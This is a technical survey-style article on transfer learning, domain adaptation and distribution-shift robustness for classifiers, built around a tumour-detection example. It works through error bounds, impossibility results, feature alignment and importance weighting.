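# Transfer Learning, Domain Adaptation and Robustness to Distribution Shift in Classifiers

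## What transfer learning, domain adaptation and robustness each ask of a classifier

Transfer learning, domain adaptation and robustness to distribution shift are areas of machine learning research that deal with classifiers trained on one body of data and then used on another. A *classifier* is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a message, and returns one class from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that mark cancer on microscope slides. Accuracy often falls when the new data differ from the old. The three areas make different assumptions about what the designer knows of the new data and what counts as success there.

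A tumour detector illustrates the differences. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a slide, and the label indicates whether pathologists marked any tumour in the middle of it. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from 10 slides at another (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). Hospitals see different patients and stain tissue differently. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025) also lists differences in scanner resolution and lighting.

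Suppose a laboratory has a working tumour detector from the three hospitals. If a colleague wants to reuse it to grade tumours in another tissue, and can label a few dozen examples, the task is transfer learning. If a fourth hospital wants a tumour detector and sends its own unlabelled slides, the task is domain adaptation. If a manufacturer wants to sell the detector to hospitals it has not yet identified, the task is domain generalization, which is one form of robustness.

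### Training by minimizing average error

Write $X$ for a patch, $Y$ for its label, and $P(X,Y)$ for the distribution that describes how often each combination occurs. A *loss* $\ell$ puts a price on each prediction, and the *risk* of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

If a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, the risk is just the error rate. Nobody has $P$ itself, only $n$ labelled examples, so the trainer picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on those:

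$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), or ordinary training. Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that it works because, when the examples are independent draws from $P$, the empirical risk approaches the true risk by the law of large numbers. In practice, trainers use a smoother loss, because one that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient.

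That argument applies only to $P$. A *domain* is a distribution of inputs and labels. The *source domain* $S$ supplies the training data, and the *target domain* $T$ is where people use or test the classifier. Another million patches from the same three hospitals would improve the estimate of $R_S$, but the fourth hospital needs to know $R_T$.

ERM also favours any feature that lowers training error, regardless of why it does. If one of the three hospitals had sent mostly cancerous slides and used a darker stain, dark colour would help predict tumour in training but not at the next hospital. Researchers call this link between colour and tumour a *spurious correlation*.

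### Which part of the distribution moves

*Distribution shift* means any difference between source and target. Probability theory splits the joint distribution in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. In *covariate shift* $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not: some kinds of patch become more common, but a given patch is as likely to be tumour as before. In *label shift*, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not: tumours become rarer or commoner but look the same. In *concept shift* $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, so the same patch now has a different chance of carrying the label "tumour".

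A toy example shows how differently these behave. Each patch has one feature, whether its cell nuclei look crowded or sparse, and the detector labels a patch "tumour" whenever they look crowded. The counts below are invented and are given per 1,000 patches.

| Domain | Crowded, tumour | Crowded, normal | Sparse, tumour | Sparse, normal | Detector's error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
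| Source | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 20% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 200 | 25 | 175 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Label shift | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 28% | 10% |
| Concept shift | 450 | 150 | 250 | 150 | 40% | 30% |

Under covariate shift, the number of crowded patches rises from 600 to 800, and three quarters of them are still tumour. The detector makes more mistakes, but no other rule based on this feature would make fewer.

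Label shift is nastier than it looks. Tumours fall from 500 per 1,000 to 100, as they might if a hospital began screening healthy people, while nine in ten tumours still look crowded. Yet only a quarter of crowded patches are now tumour, so the rule with the fewest errors answers "normal" every time. (It would also be a useless tumour detector, which is a fair warning about error rates.)

In the last row, the pathologists' labelling criterion changes. Suppose the new hospital counts small stray clusters of cancer cells as tumour and the first three hospitals did not. The patches look the same as before, but the share of sparse patches labelled tumour rises from one eighth to five eighths.

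The shifts also need different repairs. Under label shift, a trainer who knows the new class frequencies can reweight the source data, counting each tumour 0.2 times and each normal patch 1.8 times, which makes the source row identical to the label-shift row. Under covariate shift, the weights depend only on how common each kind of patch is, so unlabelled patches are enough to estimate them. Under concept shift, unlabelled slides would not show that the pathologists had changed the rule, and Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation is impossible without labelled target data.

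Real shifts rarely fit one category. A new stain is formally a covariate shift, but if it produces colours that the source hospitals never produced, the source data has no patches with those colours to learn from or reweight. Papers also define the categories differently. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) treat new classes as concept shift, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given an image of a fox.

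### What each setting allows and demands

The best-known map of the field makes domain adaptation a kind of transfer learning. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010), use "domain" more narrowly than most later authors, for the input space together with $P(X)$. They put the label space and $P(Y \mid X)$ into a separate object, the *task*. Transfer learning, by their definition, uses knowledge from a source domain and task to improve prediction in a target where the domain, the task or both differ. They then divide it:

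- *Inductive* transfer: the task changes, and the learner needs some labelled target data. Grading another tissue belongs here.
- *Transductive* transfer: the task stays the same, the domain changes, and the learner has unlabelled target data but no target labels. This is domain adaptation, and the fourth hospital's request.
- *Unsupervised* transfer: neither side has labels, and the goal is something like clustering.

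The manufacturer's request doesn't fit this taxonomy, since even the transductive setting requires some target data at training time. Pan and Yang's definitions also make label shift a change of task, because it changes $P(Y \mid X)$ (in the toy case, from 75% to 25% for crowded patches), even though the job is still to find tumours. Kouw and Loog instead define domain adaptation as any case in which the input and label spaces stay fixed and only the probabilities change. *Trustworthy Transfer Learning* (Wu and He, 2024) uses "transfer learning" broadly, for everything from adaptation to generalization on unseen domains.

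Common usage is looser than any of these but fairly stable. "Transfer learning" usually means that the learner gets some target labels, often for a new task. "Domain adaptation" means that the task stays the same and the target is known but usually unlabelled. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines *domain generalization* as learning from one or more source domains to keep error low on a target the learner has no access to during training. In one of its examples, the learner trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings and is tested on photographs.

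*Adversarial robustness* is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered, within a set limit, in order to cause errors. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) turned it into an optimization problem. The designer first specifies the attacks to resist, for example any change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ that moves each pixel by at most a small amount, and then solves

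$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner step finds the most damaging alteration of each patch, and the outer step trains against it.

| Setting | What the learner sees | May the task change? | Average or worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Labelled source data, or a model pretrained on such data; usually some labelled target examples | Yes | Average over the target |
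| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data; usually unlabelled target inputs | No | Average over the target |
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from one or more source domains; nothing from the target | No | Disputed: average over unseen domains, or the worst of them |
| Adversarial robustness | Labelled source data and a stated set of alterations | No | Worst alteration of each input, averaged over inputs |

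The middle columns follow the surveys. Tamang and colleagues separate the first three settings by access to target data. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) states that the labels may change in transfer learning but not in domain adaptation, and that the objective in both is to minimize expected loss on the target.

The dispute in the last column is about substance. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual formulations. One minimizes average risk over a distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ of possible domains $e$, and the other minimizes risk in the worst domain of a set $\mathcal{E}$:

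$$\min_h \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\,R_e(h) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_h \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(h).$$

Suppose detector A errs on 5% of patches at nine of ten future hospitals and 45% at the tenth, for an average of 9%, while detector B errs on 12% at all ten. A has the lower average error, but B has the lower worst-case error. Eastwood and colleagues object to both criteria because a good average can hide places where the classifier fails badly, and worst-case training tends to protect against unlikely outcomes. They propose minimizing a quantile instead, the risk that the classifier does not exceed with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, A is again better (5% against 12%), and at $\alpha = 1$ the criterion becomes the worst case.

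Koh and colleagues choose the performance measure to suit the application. They judge the tumour detector by its average accuracy at the unseen hospital. For *subpopulation shift*, where the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions, they usually judge a classifier by its performance on the group with the highest error. They reason that an online-comment filter has to work for comments about each demographic group, including those with few training examples.

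### Reusing a pretrained model

Most transfer learning with neural networks trains a network on one dataset and then adapts it to another. An image classifier of this kind has an *encoder*, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which turns the features into a class. *Pretraining* fits the encoder on a large, general dataset. *Fine-tuning* then continues training the whole network on a smaller, specific dataset. *Linear probing* instead freezes the encoder and fits only a new linear last layer, which requires far fewer labels because there are far fewer parameters to fit.

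For the tissue-grading request, fine-tuning would let the encoder learn what the new tissue looks like, at the risk of overfitting a few dozen examples. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) treats learning with plentiful source data and few target labels as inductive transfer, and adds a penalty that keeps the new solution close to the pretrained one. With linear probing, the risk is that the frozen features lack what the new task needs. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, saw this when they tested classifiers on different subtypes of a class from those in training, such as different breeds of dog. Accuracy dropped by more than 30% in most cases, and retraining the last layer on target data recovered only part of the loss.

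A *zero-shot classifier* uses no labelled examples of the task. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map into the same feature space. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, which gives about a billion possible pairings. Training pulls the features of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart.

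This lets CLIP classify images given only a list of class names. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose caption is closest to it in feature space. This zero-shot method reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, an earlier network, needed the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images to do as well. A linear probe on CLIP's features needed 16 labelled examples per class to match the zero-shot result. However, probes trained on all of a dataset's labels usually beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 percentage points.

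Zero-shot CLIP performed poorly at detecting lymph node tumours. Radford and colleagues doubted that the test was fair, since almost no human could do the task without instruction either. Even so, a laboratory with no labels could not rely on CLIP to detect these tumours.

CLIP also doesn't fit neatly into the table above. It sees no examples labelled for the task, as in domain generalization, but the task is new, as in transfer learning. Because it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, it is hard to be sure which domains are unseen. Radford and colleagues remark that on many standard image datasets, zero-shot accuracy measures robustness to distribution shift more than generalization to new tasks. The same accuracy figure can therefore be evidence about transfer or about robustness, depending on how one interprets the test.

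### One goal or several

There is a tidy way to unite most of this. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of target distributions that the designer considers possible, and choose the classifier that does best in the worst of them:

$$\min_h \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(h)$$

For the manufacturer, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distribution of every hospital that might buy the product. The fourth hospital's unlabelled slides determine $P(X)$ and leave only the labels uncertain, so $\mathcal{U}$ shrinks, and with enough labels it shrinks to a single distribution. Adversarial robustness also fits this description, with $\mathcal{U}$ containing every distribution that an attacker can produce by altering each source input within the limit. On this view, the settings share one goal and differ only in how much the designer knows. Some recent methods fall between these settings. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information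 via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs to define the set of distributions to guard against, provided that source and target inputs overlap enough.

But problems of the same form can have different solutions. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with skin cancer diagnosis in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* A predictor that uses only the causes of the disease is safe if symptoms present differently in another population, but it discards good evidence at a clinic where one symptom has not changed. They argue that once some target data exist, robustness to worst-case targets may make the predictor worse on the target that matters. A change that helps the manufacturer can therefore hurt the fourth hospital.

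The formula takes a maximum, while much of the field takes an average. It also doesn't apply to the colleague's task with the other tissue, because a detector that outputs "tumour" or "normal" has no error rate on a scale of grades. If anything carries over to that task, it is the encoder. Are transfer learning, domain adaptation and robustness one goal pursued with different information, or different goals that start from the same problem?

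## Theory: when a classifier trained on one domain can be guaranteed to work on another

A laboratory has to know something about a new hospital before it can promise a low error rate there. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), on which much subsequent theory builds, shows what it must know by proving an upper limit on target error. The limit is the sum of three quantities, and a laboratory without target labels can estimate only two of them.

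### The bound and its proof

The result concerns two-class problems and counts mistakes, so $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ are error rates. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of classifiers among which the trainer chooses, for example all linear classifiers on a fixed list of features. Then every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

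The first term is the source error. The second is half the *HΔH-divergence*, which compares the inputs of the two domains and ignores the labels. Take any two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ and count how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|P_S(h\neq h') - P_T(h\neq h')\big|.$$

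This measure ranges from 0 to 2. It excludes any differences between two hospitals that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could respond to.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single classifier $h^*$ that does best on both domains together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[R_S(h)+R_T(h)].$$

If no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ suits both hospitals, $\lambda$ is large.

The proof takes three lines. Write $R(h,h^*)$ for the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree.

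$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h) &\le R_T(h^*) + R_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)\\
&\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h^*) + R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $h$ can be wrong on a patch only if $h^*$ is wrong there or the two disagree. The second replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source plus half the divergence, since by definition the two disagreements differ by at most that much. The third holds because $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree on a source patch only if one of them is wrong. The source and target errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

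Suppose the tumour detector errs on 5% of source patches, half the divergence is 0.15, and the best joint classifier errs on 1% of source and 3% of target patches. The target error is then at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.24, or 24%. The actual error could be much lower, such as 4%.

The bound can be much larger than the true error. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains a single classifier that errs on 10% of patches in both domains, the divergence is zero because there are no two classifiers whose predictions could differ, $\lambda$ is 0.20, and the bound is 0.30, three times the true error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, proved a variant that compares the best source classifier with the best target classifier and gives exactly 0.10 in this case. They also extended the divergence to losses other than the error rate.

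### Measuring the divergence with a domain classifier

Because the divergence ignores labels, unlabelled slides from both hospitals are enough to estimate it. The estimate comes from training a second classifier, on equal numbers of patches from the two domains, to tell which domain each patch came from. If the best such *domain classifier* has error rate $e$, half the divergence is $1-2e$. This is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing ($e = 0.5$) and reaches its maximum of 1 when it separates the domains perfectly. The 0.15 in the example corresponds to a domain classifier that is wrong on 42.5% of patches.

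Strictly, the domain classifier has to come from the set of disagreement regions that $\mathcal{H}$ can produce, and finding the best one is computationally intractable for most classes. Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier instead, which gives a divergence value that is too low, so two hospitals may differ even if the classifier can't tell them apart. An upper limit on target error needs an upper limit on divergence, which this estimate doesn't provide.

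The other catch is sample size. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound gains a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails and $v$ is the *VC dimension* of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, $v$ is 1,601. With 5,000 inputs per domain the term is about 9.7, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes roughly 420 million.

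So the bound is more useful for showing which factors affect the error than for guaranteeing that the error will be low. Ben-David and colleagues tested it on classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained on reviews of one type of product, such as books or kitchenware, and tested on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed nothing. But training on domains that were easier to tell apart from clothing did lead to higher error on clothing.

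### Adding a few target labels

Now suppose the fourth hospital's pathologists label some of their own slides. The trainer has $n_T$ target labels, which are relevant but scarce, and $n_S$ source labels, which are plentiful but come from the wrong distribution. Ben-David and colleagues analysed the obvious compromise, a classifier that minimizes $\alpha \hat R_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\hat R_S(h)$ for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, its target error exceeds that of the best target classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ by at most

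$$2\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_S}} \;+\; 2(1-\alpha)A, \qquad A = \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The first part is the noise from finite samples, which is large when all the weight is on a few target labels. The second part is the bias from using the wrong domain, which is zero at $\alpha = 1$.

Once $n_T$ reaches $v/A^2$, the sum is smallest at $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the source data, however much there is. With values close to those of the review experiments ($v$ = 1,601 and $A$ = 0.715), this threshold is about 3,130 target labels. With 1,000 target labels and 10,000 source labels, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.27, so each target label gets nearly four times the weight of a source label.

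The weight that minimizes the upper bound on the error may not minimize the error itself. But in the review experiments, the weight that minimized an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error.

This part of the theory covers transfer learning, but only where the task stays the same. For the colleague's grading task, $\lambda$ is undefined.

### Domains that look alike and a classifier that fails

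*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how badly adaptation can fail when the divergence is small and only $\lambda$ is large. Its example is small enough to check by hand.

Twelve points are evenly spaced along a line. Counting from the left, the odd-numbered points form the target domain and have label 1, while the even-numbered points form the source domain and have label 0. The classifiers are *thresholds*, which assign 1 to everything left of a cut-off and 0 to the rest.

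| Position of the cut-off | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of all points | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between points 1 and 2 | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Between points 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Between points 3 and 4 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Between points 11 and 12 | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Right of all points | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern continues through the rows left out, so $\lambda$ is 5/6. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between their cut-offs. Source and target points alternate, so any such stretch contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. The largest gap is therefore 1/6 and the divergence is 1/3. For a threshold with no source error, the bound comes to 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, and the first row of the table reaches it: perfect on the source and wrong on every target point. (The paper states looser constants, in terms of the spacing between points.)

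More points make the example worse. With a thousand in each domain, half the divergence is 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 0.999. The best domain classifier of the permitted kind is wrong 49.95% of the time, so the domains look almost identical, yet a threshold with no source error can still misclassify every target point. Covariate shift holds however many points there are, because no point occurs in both domains and so none has two different labels.

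Replacing the thresholds, which are too crude for alternating labels, with a richer class doesn't improve the bound. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible labelling of the twelve points. One of them is right everywhere, so $\lambda$ drops to 0, but another separates the two domains perfectly, so half the divergence rises to 1 and the bound is still 1. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rise in divergence with a pair of intermingled datasets that a linear classifier can't tell apart and a nonlinear one can. A large neural network presumably also has a small $\lambda$ and a large divergence.

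### When no algorithm can succeed

The impossibility theorems hold for any learning algorithm, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it has. They concern covariate shift, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$, three conditions that people commonly offer as reasons to expect adaptation to work.

One theorem drops the assumption that $\lambda$ is small. If the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a source domain and a set of target inputs, with divergence at most $\epsilon$, on which every learner can fail. Whatever the learner's method and sample sizes, some labelling that satisfies covariate shift gives it a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

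The other theorem drops the assumption of small divergence and reaches the same conclusion with $\lambda$ at most $\epsilon$. It requires the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ to behave like thresholds on some part of the input space. Specifically, the regions they mark as 1 there must be nested, and there must be more than two of them.

The twelve points show why. Suppose the target labels are either all 1 or all 0. In both cases, covariate shift holds and the learner gets the same data. The error rates of whatever classifier it returns add up to 1 across the two cases, so in at least one case the classifier is wrong at least half the time. More data can't help, because none of it would distinguish the two cases.

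When the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, the bound guarantees that adaptation works, even with plain ERM on the source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is in a sense irrelevant here, since it can't replace either condition and adds nothing once both hold.

That sounds odd, given that reweighting can deal with covariate shift. But reweighting needs overlap between the domains, and these constructions have none.

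Overlap has a price of its own, however. Redko and colleagues report a result by Ben-David and Urner for a setting that could hardly be friendlier. Every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, the divergence is zero, covariate shift holds, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1, so one labelled target example would settle the matter. Without that example, a learner that wants excess error at most $\epsilon$ with failure probability at most $\delta$ needs at least

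$$\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

source and target examples in total, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. For a trillion possible inputs and $\epsilon+\delta = 1/4$, that is about 707,000. The square root is familiar from the birthday problem: the learner has to come across the same input in both samples before a source label reveals anything about the target.

### Making the features look alike

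A natural approach is to shrink the divergence term. Domain-adversarial training tries to do this by training an encoder to learn features on which a domain classifier does no better than chance. If the source error also stays low, two of the three terms are small, but this does not guarantee that the third is.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that $\lambda$ can rise from its best value, 0, to one so high that no classifier does well on both domains. In their example, the source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 labels both domains perfectly, so $\lambda = 0$.

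Now let the encoder add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can separate them. But the source label is 1 in the upper half of the interval, and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any classifier on these features is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The source error and the divergence can both be zero while the classifier gets every target input wrong, so a trainer who measured only those two quantities would not detect the failure.

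In that example, half of each domain has the label 1, and the harm comes from aligning one class in the source with the other class in the target. When label frequencies differ between domains, perfect alignment does harm however the classes are matched. In the earlier label-shift case, 50% of patches at the source hospitals contain tumour, compared with 10% at the new one. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any classifier built on them predicts tumour equally often in both. A classifier with no source error therefore labels 50% of patches at the new hospital as tumour, and at least 40% of all patches there must be false alarms.

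Zhao and colleagues prove a general inequality of this kind, which also covers imperfect alignment. Write $D$ for the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that runs from 0 to 1, and $Z$ for the features. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(D(S_Y,T_Y) - D(S_Z,T_Z)\big)^2.$$

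In the hospital case with perfect alignment, this bound gives about 7%, much weaker than the 40% from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not the tightest possible. It matters because it shows that, with fixed label frequencies, aligning the features more closely raises the minimum joint error.

They looked for the effect in classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers, using domain-adversarial training on four pairs of datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose in fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but aligning the wrong classes would produce the same curve.

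The same paper offers an upper bound without $\lambda$, in which the last term is the disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules. That term is zero under covariate shift, but this does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the bound can hold only if the class used to measure the divergence is rich enough to contain the true labelling rule. In the twelve-point example, measuring the divergence with thresholds would give a bound of 0 + 1/6 + 0 for a classifier whose true target error is 1. With a class that contains the true rule, half the divergence is 1.

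It is better to align the features class by class, so that tumours have the same feature distribution in both domains, and so does normal tissue, whatever the proportions of the two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues call this condition *generalized label shift* in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). Where it holds, the joint error is at most twice the source error on the worst class.

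Under the same condition, unlabelled target data are enough to calculate the new class frequencies. In the toy example of crowded and sparse nuclei, the detector labels 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal patches as tumour on the source. After the label shift, it labels 36% of all patches as tumour. Only a mixture of 10% tumour and 90% normal patches produces that rate, which gives the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 that the trainer previously had to know in advance. But the calculation relies on the condition, and checking the condition requires target labels.

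### Ways around the worst case

The impossibility theorems consider the worst case, where the labelling is chosen to make a given learner fail, but real tasks are usually less adverse. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead studies the average error over possible tasks, each made up of source inputs, target inputs and one labelling rule for both. It assumes that the learner knows the probability distribution over these tasks. The best learner then keeps the rules that agree with the source labels, weights them by their probability given all the data, and gives each target input its most probable label. The remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a minimum average error for every learner.

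The HΔH-divergence is a flawed measure of difficulty because it is symmetric, while transfer can be harder in one direction than the other. Suppose one hospital's slides are full of borderline patches and another's contain only clear cases. A detector trained on the borderline patches learns where the boundary lies and handles the clear ones easily, but a detector trained on the clear cases may misclassify the borderline ones. In a geometric version with points on a circle, the best achievable error is 0 in one direction and 25% in the other, although the divergence is the same.

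In another example, the boundary in every task passes through the middle of the target inputs, so a learner can locate it from their position. The best learner makes no errors, even though half the divergence is 1, its maximum. These results depend on knowing how tasks are distributed, and a laboratory with slides from three hospitals does not know that.

Another way out is to let the learner refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that look at labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs and then either reject or return a classifier with a guarantee. For many classes the test compares simple statistics of the inputs, such as averages, variances and correlations up to some order, and rejects if the target's differ from the source's. This avoids computing the divergence, for which all known algorithms take exponential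 time even for linear classifiers. (*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) contains the first proof that computing it is hard in general.)

Accepted classifiers still have target error of up to a constant times $\lambda$, plus a small $\epsilon$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no such algorithm can remove the dependence on $\lambda$. The efficient versions also need source inputs from a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. The algorithm only has to accept when source and target inputs have the same distribution, so one that rejected every real shift would meet the definition.

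### What each setting can measure

All three settings can measure source error. They differ in what they can learn about the other two terms.

| Setting | Divergence | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning, same task, some target labels | Estimated from inputs | Estimated from the labels, roughly if they are few |
| Domain adaptation, no target labels | Estimated from inputs, and an encoder can reduce it | Unknown, and reducing the divergence can raise it |
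| Domain generalization | Unknown | Unknown |

With many target labels the bound is hardly needed, since the trainer can measure the target error directly. Ben-David and colleagues likewise note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ well would not need to adapt a source classifier. Domain adaptation therefore has to assume that $\lambda$ is small. This is reasonable for product reviews, because "excellent" is praise for both a book and a deep fryer. Most of the other bounds that Redko and colleagues collect also contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, in discussing the bound with $\lambda$, that making inputs look similar can't create labels where the source has no information.

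Target error is easier to measure in adversarial robustness. The designer specifies which alterations count and assumes that they leave the label unchanged, so anyone can generate labelled target examples and test the classifier on them. The test underestimates the error if the search for alterations misses the most damaging ones.

The manufacturer has no target inputs, so it can't estimate the divergence. It can only train domain classifiers to estimate how much the hospitals it knows differ from one another. To get a guarantee, it has to assume that the next hospital will differ from them by no more than some stated amount, and data from the known hospitals can't confirm that assumption.

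An example that Redko and colleagues take from the literature shows how much unlabelled target inputs can help. Three points lie on a line, with label 1 at both ends and label 0 at the midpoint. The source contains all three equally often, while the target contains the midpoint and only one of the ends. A linear classifier can be right about the midpoint and either end, but never about all three, so a classifier that is right on one possible target is wrong half the time on the other. No amount of labelled source data shows which end the target contains, but a single unlabelled target input from that end is enough to settle it.

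## Controlled experiments: methods that use unlabelled data from the target domain

The laboratory has to decide what to do with the unlabelled slides from the fourth hospital. Every adaptation method relies on some assumption that the laboratory can't confirm from these slides, but large experiments on real data give some idea of how often these assumptions are good enough.

### Reweighting the source data

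*Importance weighting* trains on source examples but counts each one in proportion to how much more common it is in the target. Kouw and Loog derive it by multiplying and dividing the target risk by the source probability:

$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big], \qquad w(x,y)=\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}.$$

Under covariate shift, the label probabilities cancel, so the weight becomes $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. As an example with invented numbers, suppose patches come in three shades of stain and the trainer is choosing between detectors A and B.

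| Stain | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 60% | 10% | 1/6 | 5% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Dark | 10% | 60% | 6 | 40% | 10% |

On the source, A errs on 10% of patches and B on 16%, so ordinary training picks A. The weighted source error of A is

$$0.6\cdot\tfrac16\cdot 0.05 + 0.3\cdot 1\cdot 0.10 + 0.1\cdot 6\cdot 0.40 = 0.275,$$

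which is exactly its target error. For B the same sum gives 0.11, so weighting picks B without a single target label.

The dark patches make up a tenth of the source data but carry 60% of the total weight. If they had been one patch in a thousand, each would have counted 600 times, and the choice would have depended on a handful of examples. Kouw and Loog show that the variance of the weights can be infinite even when the source and target inputs are both Gaussian with the same mean. This happens if the source variance is 1 and the target variance is above 2. Training then depends almost entirely on a few examples.

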